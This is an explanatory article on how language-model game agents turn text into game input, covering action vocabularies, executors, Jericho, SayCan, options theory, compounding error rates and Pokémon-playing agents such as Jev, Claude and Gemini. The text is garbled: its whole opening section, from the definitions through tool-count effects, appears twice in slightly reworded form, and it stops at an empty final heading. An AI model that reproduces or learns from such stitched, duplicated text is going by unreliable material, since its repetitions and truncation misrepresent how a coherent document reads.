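# Grounding language models in low-level game interfaces: how action vocabularies shape what an agent can do

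## How a model's text becomes a move in a game

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and in most current versions images too, and produces text. A video game accepts key presses, mouse movements, controller buttons or commands in a fixed format, so a model can play only if other software turns its text into input that has an effect in the game. Researchers have built such software for text adventures, Pokémon, Minecraft, StarCraft and many other games. Games are cheap and safe places to test an agent (a model that acts repeatedly towards a goal), and the same problem arises when a model has to operate a robot or a desktop computer.

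The *action vocabulary* is the full set of actions a model may issue, with their names and arguments. *Grounding* means linking the model's text output to actions that have a definite effect in the game. A *primitive action* is the smallest input the game or its simulator accepts, such as one key press. A *composite action*, such as "go to the shop", is one choice by the model that the software carries out as many primitive actions. The *executor* is the software that checks the model's output and turns it into game input. The *harness* is everything that surrounds the model and lets it play: prompts, memory, tools, information about the game, and the executor.

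Whoever builds the harness picks the action vocabulary, and can give the model five buttons, forty named commands or a whole programming language for the same game. The choice affects what the agent can reach, how often it errs, how fast it acts and what a person overseeing it can check.

### From observation to game input

Play runs in a loop. The game produces an observation, which may be a screenshot, a text description or a table of data. The harness puts it into the model's prompt, and the model writes an output. The executor turns that output into game input, the game changes, and the loop starts again with a new observation. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this closed loop of perception and action to frame the whole field.

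*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual formal notation to language models. At time t the game is in a state s, and the agent receives an observation o = O(s) that shows only part of that state. For example, the room behind a closed door is part of s but not of o. After the agent takes an action a, the next state s′ is drawn from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a). The paper divides a model's output into text, which doesn't change the game world, and actions, which do, so a model can reason for three paragraphs about a door to the east without moving the character.

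The executor can be written as a function f(x, s) that takes the model's text x, and often data about the game state s, and returns a sequence of primitive actions. An executor that reads s can do part of the playing instead of only translating the model's text.

For example, a character in a top-down, grid-based game might have to reach and open a door nine tiles east and four tiles north.

With buttons, the vocabulary is up, down, left, right and A. The task takes thirteen steps and a press of A, so the model goes through the loop fourteen times if it issues one button at a time. The executor does almost nothing, and the model has to work out where the character is from each new picture. If a table blocks the way, the character stays put, but the model's count of steps still goes up by one.

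With named actions, the model writes go_to(door) and then open(door). Both are *semantic actions*, named for their meaning in the game rather than for the key that triggers them. Only the first is clearly composite, since opening the door may be a single press of A. To carry out go_to, the executor needs a map and a way to find routes. Hu and colleagues describe some agents that use A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and others that use a *low-level policy*, a smaller trained network that turns an abstract action into primitive ones. The model makes two decisions, and the executor handles the route around the table.

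With a short program, the model writes everything at once:

```
while not next_to(door):
    step_towards(door)
if locked(door):
    use(key, door)
open(door)
```

One output covers the walk, the door and a contingency. Hu and colleagues point out two practical merits of code. Software can check it before running it, with error messages that help the model correct itself, and an agent can store a working function and reuse it. The drawback is that the code must account in advance for what may go wrong. If a guard steps into the room while the loop runs, the model gets that information only when the program ends.

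### Tying free text to permitted actions

A model may write "I'll walk over and try the handle", but no game accepts that as a move. Text adventures, where the player types commands in English, show how large the gap between possible text and useful commands can be. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, a software environment in which learning agents play such games. A 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word strings. Perhaps 100 million of those are grammatical commands the game can parse, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation.

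Jericho can find that hundred by brute force. It saves the game, takes each command template (such as "put ... in ..."), fills the blanks with the objects present, runs the command, checks whether the game's internal record of objects and places has changed, and restores the save. An agent can then choose from the list of valid actions this produces. Over 32 games, an agent that chose from the list earned on average 10.7% of the maximum score, against 6.1% for an agent that filled in the templates itself and 1.8% for random play from a few stock commands. Both learning agents used the list, but the template agent used it only as a training signal. The gap is therefore better evidence than most such comparisons of how the form of the choice affects scores, although the two networks also differed.

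The list gives the agent a lot of help, though. The software lists a command only after trying it and confirming that it works, so an entry such as "unlock chest with key" gives away much of the puzzle. Hausknecht and colleagues class this and similar aids as handicaps and report which agents used them. The practice has continued with newer agents. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the valid actions of a Jericho game into a language model's prompt, forbids all others, and asks for the answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields.

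If the model writes its own commands, the simplest executor parses them and rejects any that don't fit. Many games ignore an invalid command, as Hu and colleagues note, so the model loses a turn and gets no explanation. A better executor reports why it rejected a command. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), a second model translated free-form descriptions into structured actions, and when an action lacked a parameter, the planning model received an error message and a request to try again.

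An executor can also replace the model's phrase with the valid action closest to it in meaning. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested this in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of basic action. The software converted the model's phrase and every admissible action into vectors that represent their meaning. It then picked the action whose vector pointed in the most similar direction, with some extra weight for phrases that the model rated likely. "Open TV" could become "switch on TV", for example. The software wrote the substituted action back into the prompt, so the model continued from the step the environment would carry out. Together with a better-chosen example in the prompt, this raised the share of executable plans from 18% to 79%, but human judges found the plans somewhat less correct. This reflects a weakness of nearest matching,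 which always finds an action even when none fits, and carrying out a wrong action can do more harm than failing to carry out the right one. Huang and colleagues therefore made the program stop when the best match scored below a threshold.

SayCan, a robot system from Google, took the free writing away altogether. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed set of trained skills, each with a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill, the language model supplied the probability of that description as the next step of the instruction, p(ℓ | i), where ℓ is the description and i the instruction. A separate trained function estimated the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state s, p(c | s, ℓ), where c stands for completion. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product:

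p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

SayCan scores each candidate action on two factors, usefulness and feasibility. Picking up an apple may be the most useful next step towards a snack, but if no apple is in view, its feasibility is near zero, so the robot looks for one first. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time. Without the feasibility factor, it did so 67% of the time. Letting the model write freely and then matching its text to the nearest available action gave 74%. The gap was widest on the eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where SayCan chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 18% without the feasibility factor and 36% with free writing and matching.

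Scoring takes more work as the number of options grows. The probability of a phrase is also a product over its tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), so long commands score lower than short ones merely because of their length. Hu and colleagues describe a later agent, TWOSOME, that corrects for this. When SayCan was developed, Ahn and colleagues observed that even careful prompting sometimes produced steps outside the permitted set or in a form that software could not easily parse.

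Tool schemas address that complaint more directly. A schema is a machine-readable description of each permitted call: its name, its arguments and the values they may take. Software can check a finished output against the schema, as in parse and reject, or it can block every next token that would break the format while the model is writing. Blocking makes malformed calls impossible, but the model can still produce a well-formed call that cannot work, such as open(door) in a room without a door. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that tool-calling errors cluster in function names and parameters rather than in the understanding of the task. A strict schema rules out invalid function names, but it rules out invalid parameter values only if it lists the valid ones, and in a game that list changes with every room.

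The last method changes the model itself. Zhang and colleagues describe special markers in the output stream that show where an action starts and ends. Designers can go further and add *action tokens* to the model's vocabulary. Each stands for a game input, so producing the token amounts to pressing the key. The model must learn what new tokens mean through training, which takes considerable resources. Numerical codes for keys and mouse movements are a similar option that requires fewer. In all these methods, the executor controls which actions reach the game, so it can also block well-formed actions that a developer wants to rule out.

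### Actions that last

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, had a theory of composite actions long before language models played games. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an *option* by three components: the set of states in which it may start, a policy that selects primitive actions while it runs, and a condition that gives, for each state, the probability that it ends there. In their example, the option open-the-door may start wherever a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends when the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step, and an agent can mix primitive actions and longer options freely.

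These three components make a good checklist for any game command. A go_to(door) command without a condition for where it can start will fail in rooms without doors, and one with a badly chosen stopping condition may leave the character walking into a wall forever.

In principle, adding actions to a vocabulary never shrinks the set of game states an agent can reach, because every sequence of the original actions is still available. Composite actions do not enlarge that set if they consist only of primitives the agent already has. Sutton and colleagues note that the best achievable result with primitive actions alone is as good as with options.

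Replacing single steps with composite actions can leave a planner unable to solve some tasks. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells, with composite actions that each took the agent to a hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these actions alone found an optimal route in two rounds of calculation, because it advanced room by room instead of cell by cell. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with hallway actions alone could not solve the task, because every action ended in a hallway. In the learning experiments, where movement was noisy, the agent sometimes reached the goal by chance while passing through. Planning with both hallway actions and single steps had a good solution almost everywhere by the fourth round. *Coverage*, the share of what a task needs that the vocabulary can express, was incomplete only when the goal was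 inside a room and the agent had hallway actions alone.

Giving an agent more actions can make it harder to choose among them. Sutton and colleagues cited work in which extra composite actions slowed planning, and *Options of Interest* (2020) found that learning agents improved faster if they had fewer options early on. Language models do not search through options in the same way, but they also choose less accurately from long menus. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with one right answer among 5 to 160 candidates, and accuracy fell steadily as the number rose. Padding the prompt with up to 7,520 irrelevant tokens did not reproduce the decline, so prompt length alone does not explain it. With more candidates, the models' confidence in the right answer fell, and early candidates became harder to displace. Choosing in stages, first within small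 groups and then among the winners, recovered about 20 percentage points of accuracy at 160 candidates. Most of the models were fairly small open ones, though the decline also appeared in a strong closed model. A game designer could read this as an argument for nested menus, in which the model first chooses "move" and then chooses a destination.

Results from tool-using agents are more mixed. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), success fell for several of four models, though evidently not all, as the number of irrelevant tools grew. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) removed two unhelpful tools from software-debugging agents and found no significant change in accuracy, while removing the useful tool lowered it. With 25 runs per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. I conclude only that a few irrelevant tools probably do little harm to a strong model and that a hundred may do a good deal,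 not that small menus are always better.

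## How a model's text becomes a move in a game

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and in most current versions images too, and produces text. A video game accepts key presses, mouse movements, controller buttons or commands in a fixed format, so a model can play only if other software turns its text into input the game accepts. Researchers have built such software for text adventures, Pokémon, Minecraft, StarCraft and many other games. Games are cheap and safe places to test an agent (a model that acts repeatedly towards a goal), and the same translation problem arises when a model operates a robot or a desktop computer.

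The *action vocabulary* is the full set of actions a model may issue, with their names and arguments. *Grounding* means linking the model's text output to actions that have a definite effect in the game. A *primitive action* is the smallest input the game or its simulator accepts, such as one key press. A *composite action*, such as "go to the shop", is one choice by the model that the software carries out as many primitive actions. The *executor* is the software that checks the model's output and turns it into game input. The *harness* is everything around the model that lets it play: prompts, memory, tools, information about the game, and the executor.

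Whoever builds the harness chooses the action vocabulary. For the same game, they could give the model five buttons, forty named commands or a whole programming language. The choice affects what the agent can do, how often it makes mistakes, how fast it acts and what a person overseeing it can check.

### From observation to game input

A model plays a game in a loop. The game produces an observation, which may be a screenshot, a text description or a table of data, and the harness puts it into the model's prompt. The model writes an output, and the executor turns it into game input. The game then changes and produces a new observation. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this closed loop of perception and action to frame the whole field in *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*.

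*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies the usual formal notation to language models. The game is in a state s, and the agent receives an observation o = O(s) that shows only part of that state. The room behind a closed door, for example, is part of s but not of o. After the agent takes an action a, the next state s′ comes from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a). The paper divides what a model can emit into text, which changes nothing in the world, and actions, which can, so a model can reason at length about a door to the east without moving the character.

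We can describe the executor as a function f(x, s) that takes the model's text x, and often data about the game state s, and returns a sequence of primitive actions. An executor that reads only x translates the text into actions, while one that also reads s can make some of the gameplay decisions itself.

In a game seen from above on a grid of tiles, a character might have to reach and open a door that is nine tiles east and four tiles north.

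With buttons, the vocabulary is up, down, left, right and A. The job takes thirteen steps and a press of A, so the loop runs fourteen times if the model issues one button at a time. The executor does almost nothing. The model has to work out from each new picture where the character is. If a table blocks the way, the character stays put, but the model's step count still goes up by one.

With named actions, the model writes go_to(door) and then open(door). Both are *semantic actions*, named for their meaning in the game rather than the key that triggers them. Only go_to is clearly composite, since opening the door may be a single press of A. To carry out go_to, the executor needs a map and a way to find routes. Hu and colleagues describe agents that use A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, and others that use a *low-level policy*, a smaller trained network that turns an abstract action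 into primitive ones. The model makes two decisions, and the executor handles getting around the table.

With a short program, the model writes everything at once:

```
while not next_to(door):
    step_towards(door)
if locked(door):
    use(key, door)
open(door)
```

One output covers the walk, the door and a contingency. Hu and colleagues point out that software can check code before running it and return error messages, and that an agent can store a working function and reuse it. However, the model has to write code in advance for what may go wrong. If a guard steps into the room while the loop runs, that information reaches the model only when the program ends.

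### Tying free text to permitted actions

A model might write "I'll walk over and try the handle", which no game accepts as a command. Text adventures, where the player types commands in English, show how large the gap can be between what a model can write and what a game can use. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, a software environment in which learning agents play such games. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word strings. Perhaps 100 million of those are grammatical commands that the game can parse, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation.

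Jericho can find that hundred by brute force. It saves the game, takes each command template (such as "put ... in ..."), fills the blanks with the objects present, runs the command, checks whether the game's internal record of objects and places has changed, and restores the save. Over 32 games, an agent that chose from the resulting list of valid actions earned on average 10.7% of the maximum score, against 6.1% for an agent that filled in the templates itself and 1.8% for random play from a few stock commands. Both learning agents used the list, though the template agent used it only as a training signal. The gap between them is therefore better evidence than most such comparisons of how the form of the choice affects the score, although the two networks also differed.

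The list gives the agent a lot of help, though, because the software includes a command only after trying it and registering an effect. When "unlock chest with key" appears there, half the puzzle is already solved. Hausknecht and colleagues class this and similar aids as handicaps and report which agents used them. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives language models the same help by putting the valid actions of a Jericho game into the prompt. It forbids all other actions and asks for the answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields.

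If the model writes its own commands, the simplest executor parses them and rejects invalid ones. Many text games ignore an invalid command, which uses up a turn without showing the model what was wrong. A better executor returns the reason for the rejection. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), a second model translated free descriptions into structured actions, and when an action lacked a parameter, the planning model received an error message and a request to try again.

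An executor can also replace the model's phrase with the admissible action closest in meaning. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tried this in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of basic action. Their software turned the model's phrase and every admissible action into vectors of numbers that represent meaning. It then picked the action whose vector was closest in direction to the phrase's, with some extra weight for phrases the model rated likely. The aim was for "open TV" to become "switch on TV". The software wrote the substituted action back into the prompt, so the model continued from a step the environment could carry out. Together with a better-chosen example in the prompt, this raised the share of executable plans from 18% to 79%, but human judges found the plans somewhat less correct. Nearest-match has this weakness because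 it always finds an action, even when none fits, and running a wrong action can do more harm than failing to run a right one. Huang and colleagues therefore made the program stop when the best match scored below a threshold.

SayCan, a robot system from Google, took the free writing away altogether. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed set of trained skills, each with a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". For every skill, the language model supplied the probability of that description as the next step of the instruction, p(ℓ | i), where ℓ is the description and i the instruction. A separate trained function estimated the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state s, p(c | s, ℓ), where c stands for completion. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product:

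p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

One factor measures feasibility and the other measures usefulness. Picking up an apple may be the ideal next step towards a snack, but if no apple is in view, its feasibility is near zero, so the robot looks for one first. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84% of the time, compared with 67% without the feasibility factor and 74% when the model generated text freely and the nearest matching action was chosen. The gap was widest on the eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where SayCan scored 64% and the two alternatives scored 18% and 36%, respectively.

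Scoring takes more computation as the number of options grows. It also favors short commands, whether or not they are better, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). Hu and colleagues describe a later agent, TWOSOME, that corrects for length. When SayCan was developed, Ahn and colleagues observed that even careful prompting sometimes produced steps that were outside the permitted set or hard for software to parse.

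Tool schemas address that complaint more directly. A schema is a machine-readable description of each permitted call: its name, its arguments and the values they may take. Software can use it to parse and reject finished outputs again, or to block any token that would break the format while the model is writing. Blocking prevents malformed calls, but not calls that make no sense in the current situation, such as open(door) in a room without a door. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, reports that tool-calling errors cluster in function names and parameters rather than in the understanding of the task. A strict schema prevents wrong function names, but it prevents wrong parameter values only if it lists the legal ones, and in a game that list changes with every room.

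A more invasive method changes the model itself. Zhang and colleagues describe special markers in the output stream that show where an action starts and ends. Designers can go further and give the model *action tokens*, entries in its vocabulary that stand for game inputs, so that producing the token amounts to pressing the key. A model must be trained to learn what a new token means, and the same is true of numerical codes for keys and mouse movements. In all these arrangements, actions reach the game only through the executor, which can therefore also block well-formed actions that a developer wants to rule out.

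### Actions that last

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, had a theory of composite actions long before language models played games. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an *option* by three components: the set of states in which it may start, a policy that selects primitive actions while it runs, and the probability, for each state, that it ends there. In the paper's example, the option open-the-door may start wherever a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends when the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step, and an agent can freely mix primitive actions with longer options.

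The definition makes a good checklist for any game command. A go_to(door) command with no stated starting conditions will fail in rooms without doors, and one with a badly chosen stopping condition may leave the character walking into a wall forever.

In principle, adding actions to a vocabulary never shrinks the set of game states an agent can reach. Let R(V) be the set of states that some sequence of actions from vocabulary V can bring about. If W contains all of V and more, every sequence available under V is still available under W, so R(V) is a subset of R(W). Adding composite actions doesn't enlarge the reachable set if they consist only of primitives the agent already has. As Sutton and colleagues note, an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions alone.

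Replacing single-step actions with composite ones can put some goals out of reach. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms joined by hallway cells, with composite actions that took the agent to a hallway. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these actions alone found an optimal policy in two rounds of calculation, because it advanced room by room. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with hallway actions alone could never solve the task, because every action ended in a hallway. In the learning experiments, where movement was noisy, the agent sometimes reached the goal by chance while passing through. After the four single-step moves were added to the hallway actions, planning came close to the right values everywhere by the fourth round. Adding these moves restored *coverage*, the share of what a task needs that the vocabulary can express.

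Giving an agent more actions makes it harder to choose among them. Sutton and colleagues already cited work in which extra composite actions slowed planning, and *Options of Interest* (2020) found that learning agents improved faster if they had fewer options early on. Language models also have trouble with long menus. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with one right answer among 5 to 160 candidates, and accuracy fell as the number rose. Padding the prompt with up to 7,520 irrelevant tokens did not reproduce the decline, so length alone does not explain it. As candidates were added, the models became less confident in the right answer, and early candidates became harder to displace. Choosing first within small groups and then among the winners recovered about 20 percentage points of accuracy at 160 candidates. Most of the models were fairly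 small open ones, though the decline also appeared in a strong closed model. A game designer could take these results as a reason to use nested menus, in which the model first chooses "move" and then chooses where to go.

Results from tool-using agents are more mixed. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), success fell for several of the four models tested as irrelevant tools were added. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) found no significant change in accuracy when two unhelpful tools were taken away from software-debugging agents, while removing the useful one lowered accuracy. With 25 runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A few irrelevant tools probably do little harm to a strong model, but a hundred may do considerable harm.

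### The arithmetic of long chains

Composite actions often give an agent more actions to choose from, but they reduce the number of turns a game takes. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks such as email and calendars, offers a rough comparison of the two effects. When the number of available tools rose from one to seven, the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, fell from 78.2 to 62.3. When the number of successive turns rose from one to seven, it fell from 82.3 to 51.2. Added turns lowered the score more than added tools did, though longer scenarios may be harder in other ways too.

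If each decision succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the attempt, then an attempt that takes N decisions succeeds with probability p^N.

| Way of playing | Decisions | Success per decision | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button presses | 200 | 99% | 13% |
| Composite actions | 10 | 99% | 90% |
| Button presses, far more reliable | 200 | 99.95% | 90% |
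| Composite actions, executor works 95% of the time | 10 | 94% | 54% |
| Composite actions, break-even with buttons at 99% | 10 | 82% | 13% |

Each composite action here replaces twenty button presses, so a model that presses buttons has to cut its error rate to a twentieth to match ten composite choices. The lower rows of the table matter too, because a composite action succeeds only if the model picks the right one and the executor then carries it out. Its chance of success is the product of those two probabilities. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer-handling skills to SayCan, the system planned all 21 requests correctly but completed only 33% of them because the chained movements failed. Still, a composite action here can fail almost one time in five before it does worse than the twenty presses it replaces.

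Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s is ln(s) / ln(p). An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693, so a seemingly negligible improvement per step makes the feasible task ten times as long. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time and gave each agent a half-life, the task duration at which it succeeds half the time.

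All this is a first approximation, and a poor one in most games, partly because players can recover from mistakes. A character that has gone one tile too far east can step back west, so 13% is much too pessimistic for walking about a room. It fits better when a mistake can't be undone, such as saving over the only good save file. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate the difference by treating a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 3%, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 5% or recovers with probability r. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if r is zero, and about 60% do if r is 25%. The parameters are invented, but the lesson also applies to action vocabularies, because an agent has to notice an error before it can correct it. A model that presses one button at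 a time can check the result after every press, while one that launches a long composite action sees nothing until it ends, unless the executor stops early and reports. Sutton and colleagues proved a related result for options, showing that an agent that may interrupt an option when something else has become more valuable does at least as well as one that always completes it.

Errors also come in clusters. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial task of keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied table, with the whole plan spelled out. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant 99% accuracy per step would have left it at 86%. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further. Larger models were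 just as affected, while models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Keeping failed moves in a game agent's prompt may therefore lead to more failures, but *LEAD* (2026) found that carrying out each step with no memory of the others makes local errors irreversible.

Clustered errors can even help a model cross more rooms. A model that misreads one room in a hundred, and gets every press in that room wrong, has the same 99% average as a model that slips at random, yet it crosses 99 rooms out of 100. It is unsettled whether real agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Ord has changed his mind and now thinks their failure rate declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the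 failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs suggests a rising rate for five models in one data set, under assumptions that the data cannot verify, and is inconclusive for a newer data set.

### What else changes with the vocabulary

A clean experiment would change the vocabulary and nothing else. That is hard to arrange, and four other things usually move with it.

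The action vocabulary also affects what information reaches the model. A menu that includes go_to(door) reveals that there is a door, and a Jericho list reveals which commands work. Observations tend to change with the vocabulary too. Among the agents that Hu and colleagues tabulate, Cradle plays *Red Dead Redemption 2* from screen images through keyboard and mouse, while Voyager plays Minecraft from symbolic game data through code. If Voyager's approach proves more reliable, the reason may be that it acts through code or that it never has to read a screen.

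The skill built into the executor also affects results. When an agent does better with go_to(door) than with a series of arrow keys, part of the improvement comes from having the A* algorithm find the path instead of the language model. A weak executor has the opposite effect, as with the drawers in the SayCan kitchen, where the model chose the right action but the executor carried it out poorly.

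At five seconds per model call, 200 single presses take nearly 17 minutes, while ten composite choices take 50 seconds plus the time spent walking. Under *paused play*, where the game stops while the model thinks, single presses only make the run slower and more expensive. In real-time play, the guard returns long before the agent has finished 200 presses. Experimenters also set limits on runs, and a cap on model calls favours composite actions, while a cap on game steps does not.

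Training is the hardest factor to hold constant, because a model must be trained to use action tokens, whereas named functions resemble the code that general-purpose models have already seen in bulk. Text-adventure research mixes several of these factors. *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) compares language models that write their own commands with earlier agents that learned by reinforcement and picked from actions supplied by the game engine, so a difference in score could come from the model, the training or the supplied list of actions. In the SayCan experiments, replacing the language model PaLM with an older one, FLAN, lowered planning success from 84% to 70%, with the robot, its skills and the scoring rule unchanged. Keeping PaLM but removing the feasibility factor lowered it to 67%. Changing the model can therefore affect the result about as much as changing how its text is turned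 into actions.

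## Pokémon played by buttons, by navigation tools and by a menu of goals

In September 2026 an AI model called Jev finished *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy role-playing game from the 1990s, in 37 hours and 40 minutes. It made 16,150 decisions, which cost $1.65 in total. The player walks between towns, trains captured creatures in battle, wins badges from eight gym leaders, and then crosses a last cave, Victory Road, to reach the final opponents. Several well-known language models had spent months on the game, and some never finished it.

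According to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026), a developer sends the Jev model a description of a situation and a typed question, one whose answer has a fixed form, such as a choice from a list. Jev returns probabilities and a confidence score rather than text, usually in under half a second. Its maker, TypeSafe, has published no benchmark scores and warns in its documentation that Jev cannot count or do arithmetic.

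In Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Jev chose between goals such as "progress", "heal" and "train", and a program pressed the buttons. According to the developer, an earlier version in which Jev chose single buttons never left the starting town. Mathiesen streamed the game live, displayed the odds behind each decision, and published the code.

### What the program did for Jev

The executor first read the game's memory, so Jev never had to interpret a picture. The executor then converted this data into text and listed the options.

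Once Jev had picked a goal, the A* algorithm searched for a route. For each tile n, A* adds the number of steps taken to get there, g(n), to an estimate of the steps still needed, h(n). It continues from the tile with the lowest sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n). If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the route A* returns is a shortest one. A wall is a missing connection in the map, and a ledge that the character can jump down but not climb is a one-way connection. The program then converted the route into button presses.

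It also checked for loops. A model that responds only to the current state tends to give the same answer whenever that state recurs. Without this check, one bad choice could repeat until somebody stopped the run.

Jev's 16,150 answers, at half a second each, took about two and a quarter hours. The other 35 hours went on everything else, such as walking and fighting. At $0.042 per million input tokens, $1.65 pays for roughly 2,400 tokens per decision, enough for a fairly full description of the game.

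The model fails in the first town when it plays by buttons and wins the game when it chooses from a menu of goals. Three other things also changed between the two versions, so the action vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

- Jev received the state of the game as text.
- It had a guide with milestones. Mathiesen has a character from the game admit that "JEV only knew where to go next because it had a guide". (The line leads into an advertisement for his company, Frigade, which sells guidance for software users.)
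- Claude Opus 5, a large language model from Anthropic, coached Jev through its dead ends, as Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, reported.

Any of these might have got the button version out of town. The guide matters most for interpreting the result, because progress can only be judged against a destination, which the guide supplies. Still, the action vocabulary probably helped a good deal. A model that cannot count will struggle to walk nine tiles east and four north, and A* removes the need to count.

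Two easy controls would help. The first would give the button version the same text, guide and coaching. The second would replace Jev with a fixed rule, such as "heal when health is low, train when the team is weak, otherwise progress". If the rule also finished the game, Jev's judgment would explain very little of the result.

A poker test gives some reason to doubt that judgment. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) gave Jev a hand, a list of legal actions and the relevant odds, already calculated. Jev held a straight and its opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. Even when the description included the opponent's exact cards, Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything, five times out of five. So Jev can choose badly even from a menu of legal actions. Bad choices matter less in *Pokémon Red* than in poker, because a needless "train" wastes a few minutes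 and a lost battle sends the player back to a healing center with the team's experience intact.

### Claude, Gemini and o3 in 2025

The earlier runs gave language models much smaller actions. David Hershey of Anthropic created Claude Plays Pokémon, a live stream on which successive Claude models played *Pokémon Red*. Claude could press buttons or call a navigation tool that walked the character to a chosen tile on the current screen. The harness also supplied data from the game's memory, a store of notes, and a second Claude that criticized the first. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an outside account of the project, reports that Anthropic described the system prompt as mostly tips on using the tools.

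Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck for long periods. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* reports that it spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City, found the way out through a house, then jumped off a ledge and was trapped in the city again. At Mt. Moon, an early cave, it was stuck for 69 hours on its first visit. Later, it entered the cave, got lost and used a creature's digging ability to return to the entrance more than a hundred times.

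Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, *Pokémon Blue*, in May 2025. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) describes the setup, which was built by a software engineer with no connection to Google. Gemini had no automatic navigation tool. It chose which buttons to press, but it received a screenshot with a grid drawn over it, its position and other data from the game's memory, and a text map that filled in as it explored. For hard routes it could call a "pathfinder", another instance of Gemini that worked out a path by reasoning alone. Another instance planned the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, and a third reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next.

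The model with the walk-to-a-tile tool got stuck, while the one that pressed buttons with a map in its prompt finished. Because the models themselves also differed, this doesn't show that maps matter more than composite actions. But the composite action alone was clearly not enough to keep the first model from getting stuck.

*Research Notes*, a 2025 account by an anonymous hobbyist, comes closer to a fair comparison. It describes Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 playing on one harness, based on code that Hershey released, with small changes in how each model received its data. At first Claude almost never used the navigation tool, and used it badly, because it could not tell which tile had which coordinates. The hobbyist printed coordinates on the screenshot, then colored walls red, walkable tiles cyan and other characters maroon. Claude still used the tool only occasionally, and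 all three models failed at any route more complicated than a straight line.

A go_to action takes a destination as its argument, so it only helps a model that can identify the right one, and better path-finding can't correct a wrong choice. Of the three models, only o3 ever went straight to the staircase in the opening room. But it once mistook something else for a Pokémon Center, the game's healing station, and persisted in this for 800 actions, at a cost of around $100. In another run it misjudged the position of three balls on a table by two tiles and spent hundreds of actions in the wrong part of the room.

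The hobbyist doubted Gemini's advantage over Claude on this shared harness, because it might have been due to a single tree that the player has to cut down to continue. Claude could not tell this tree apart from the ordinary ones around it.

### How Claude eventually finished

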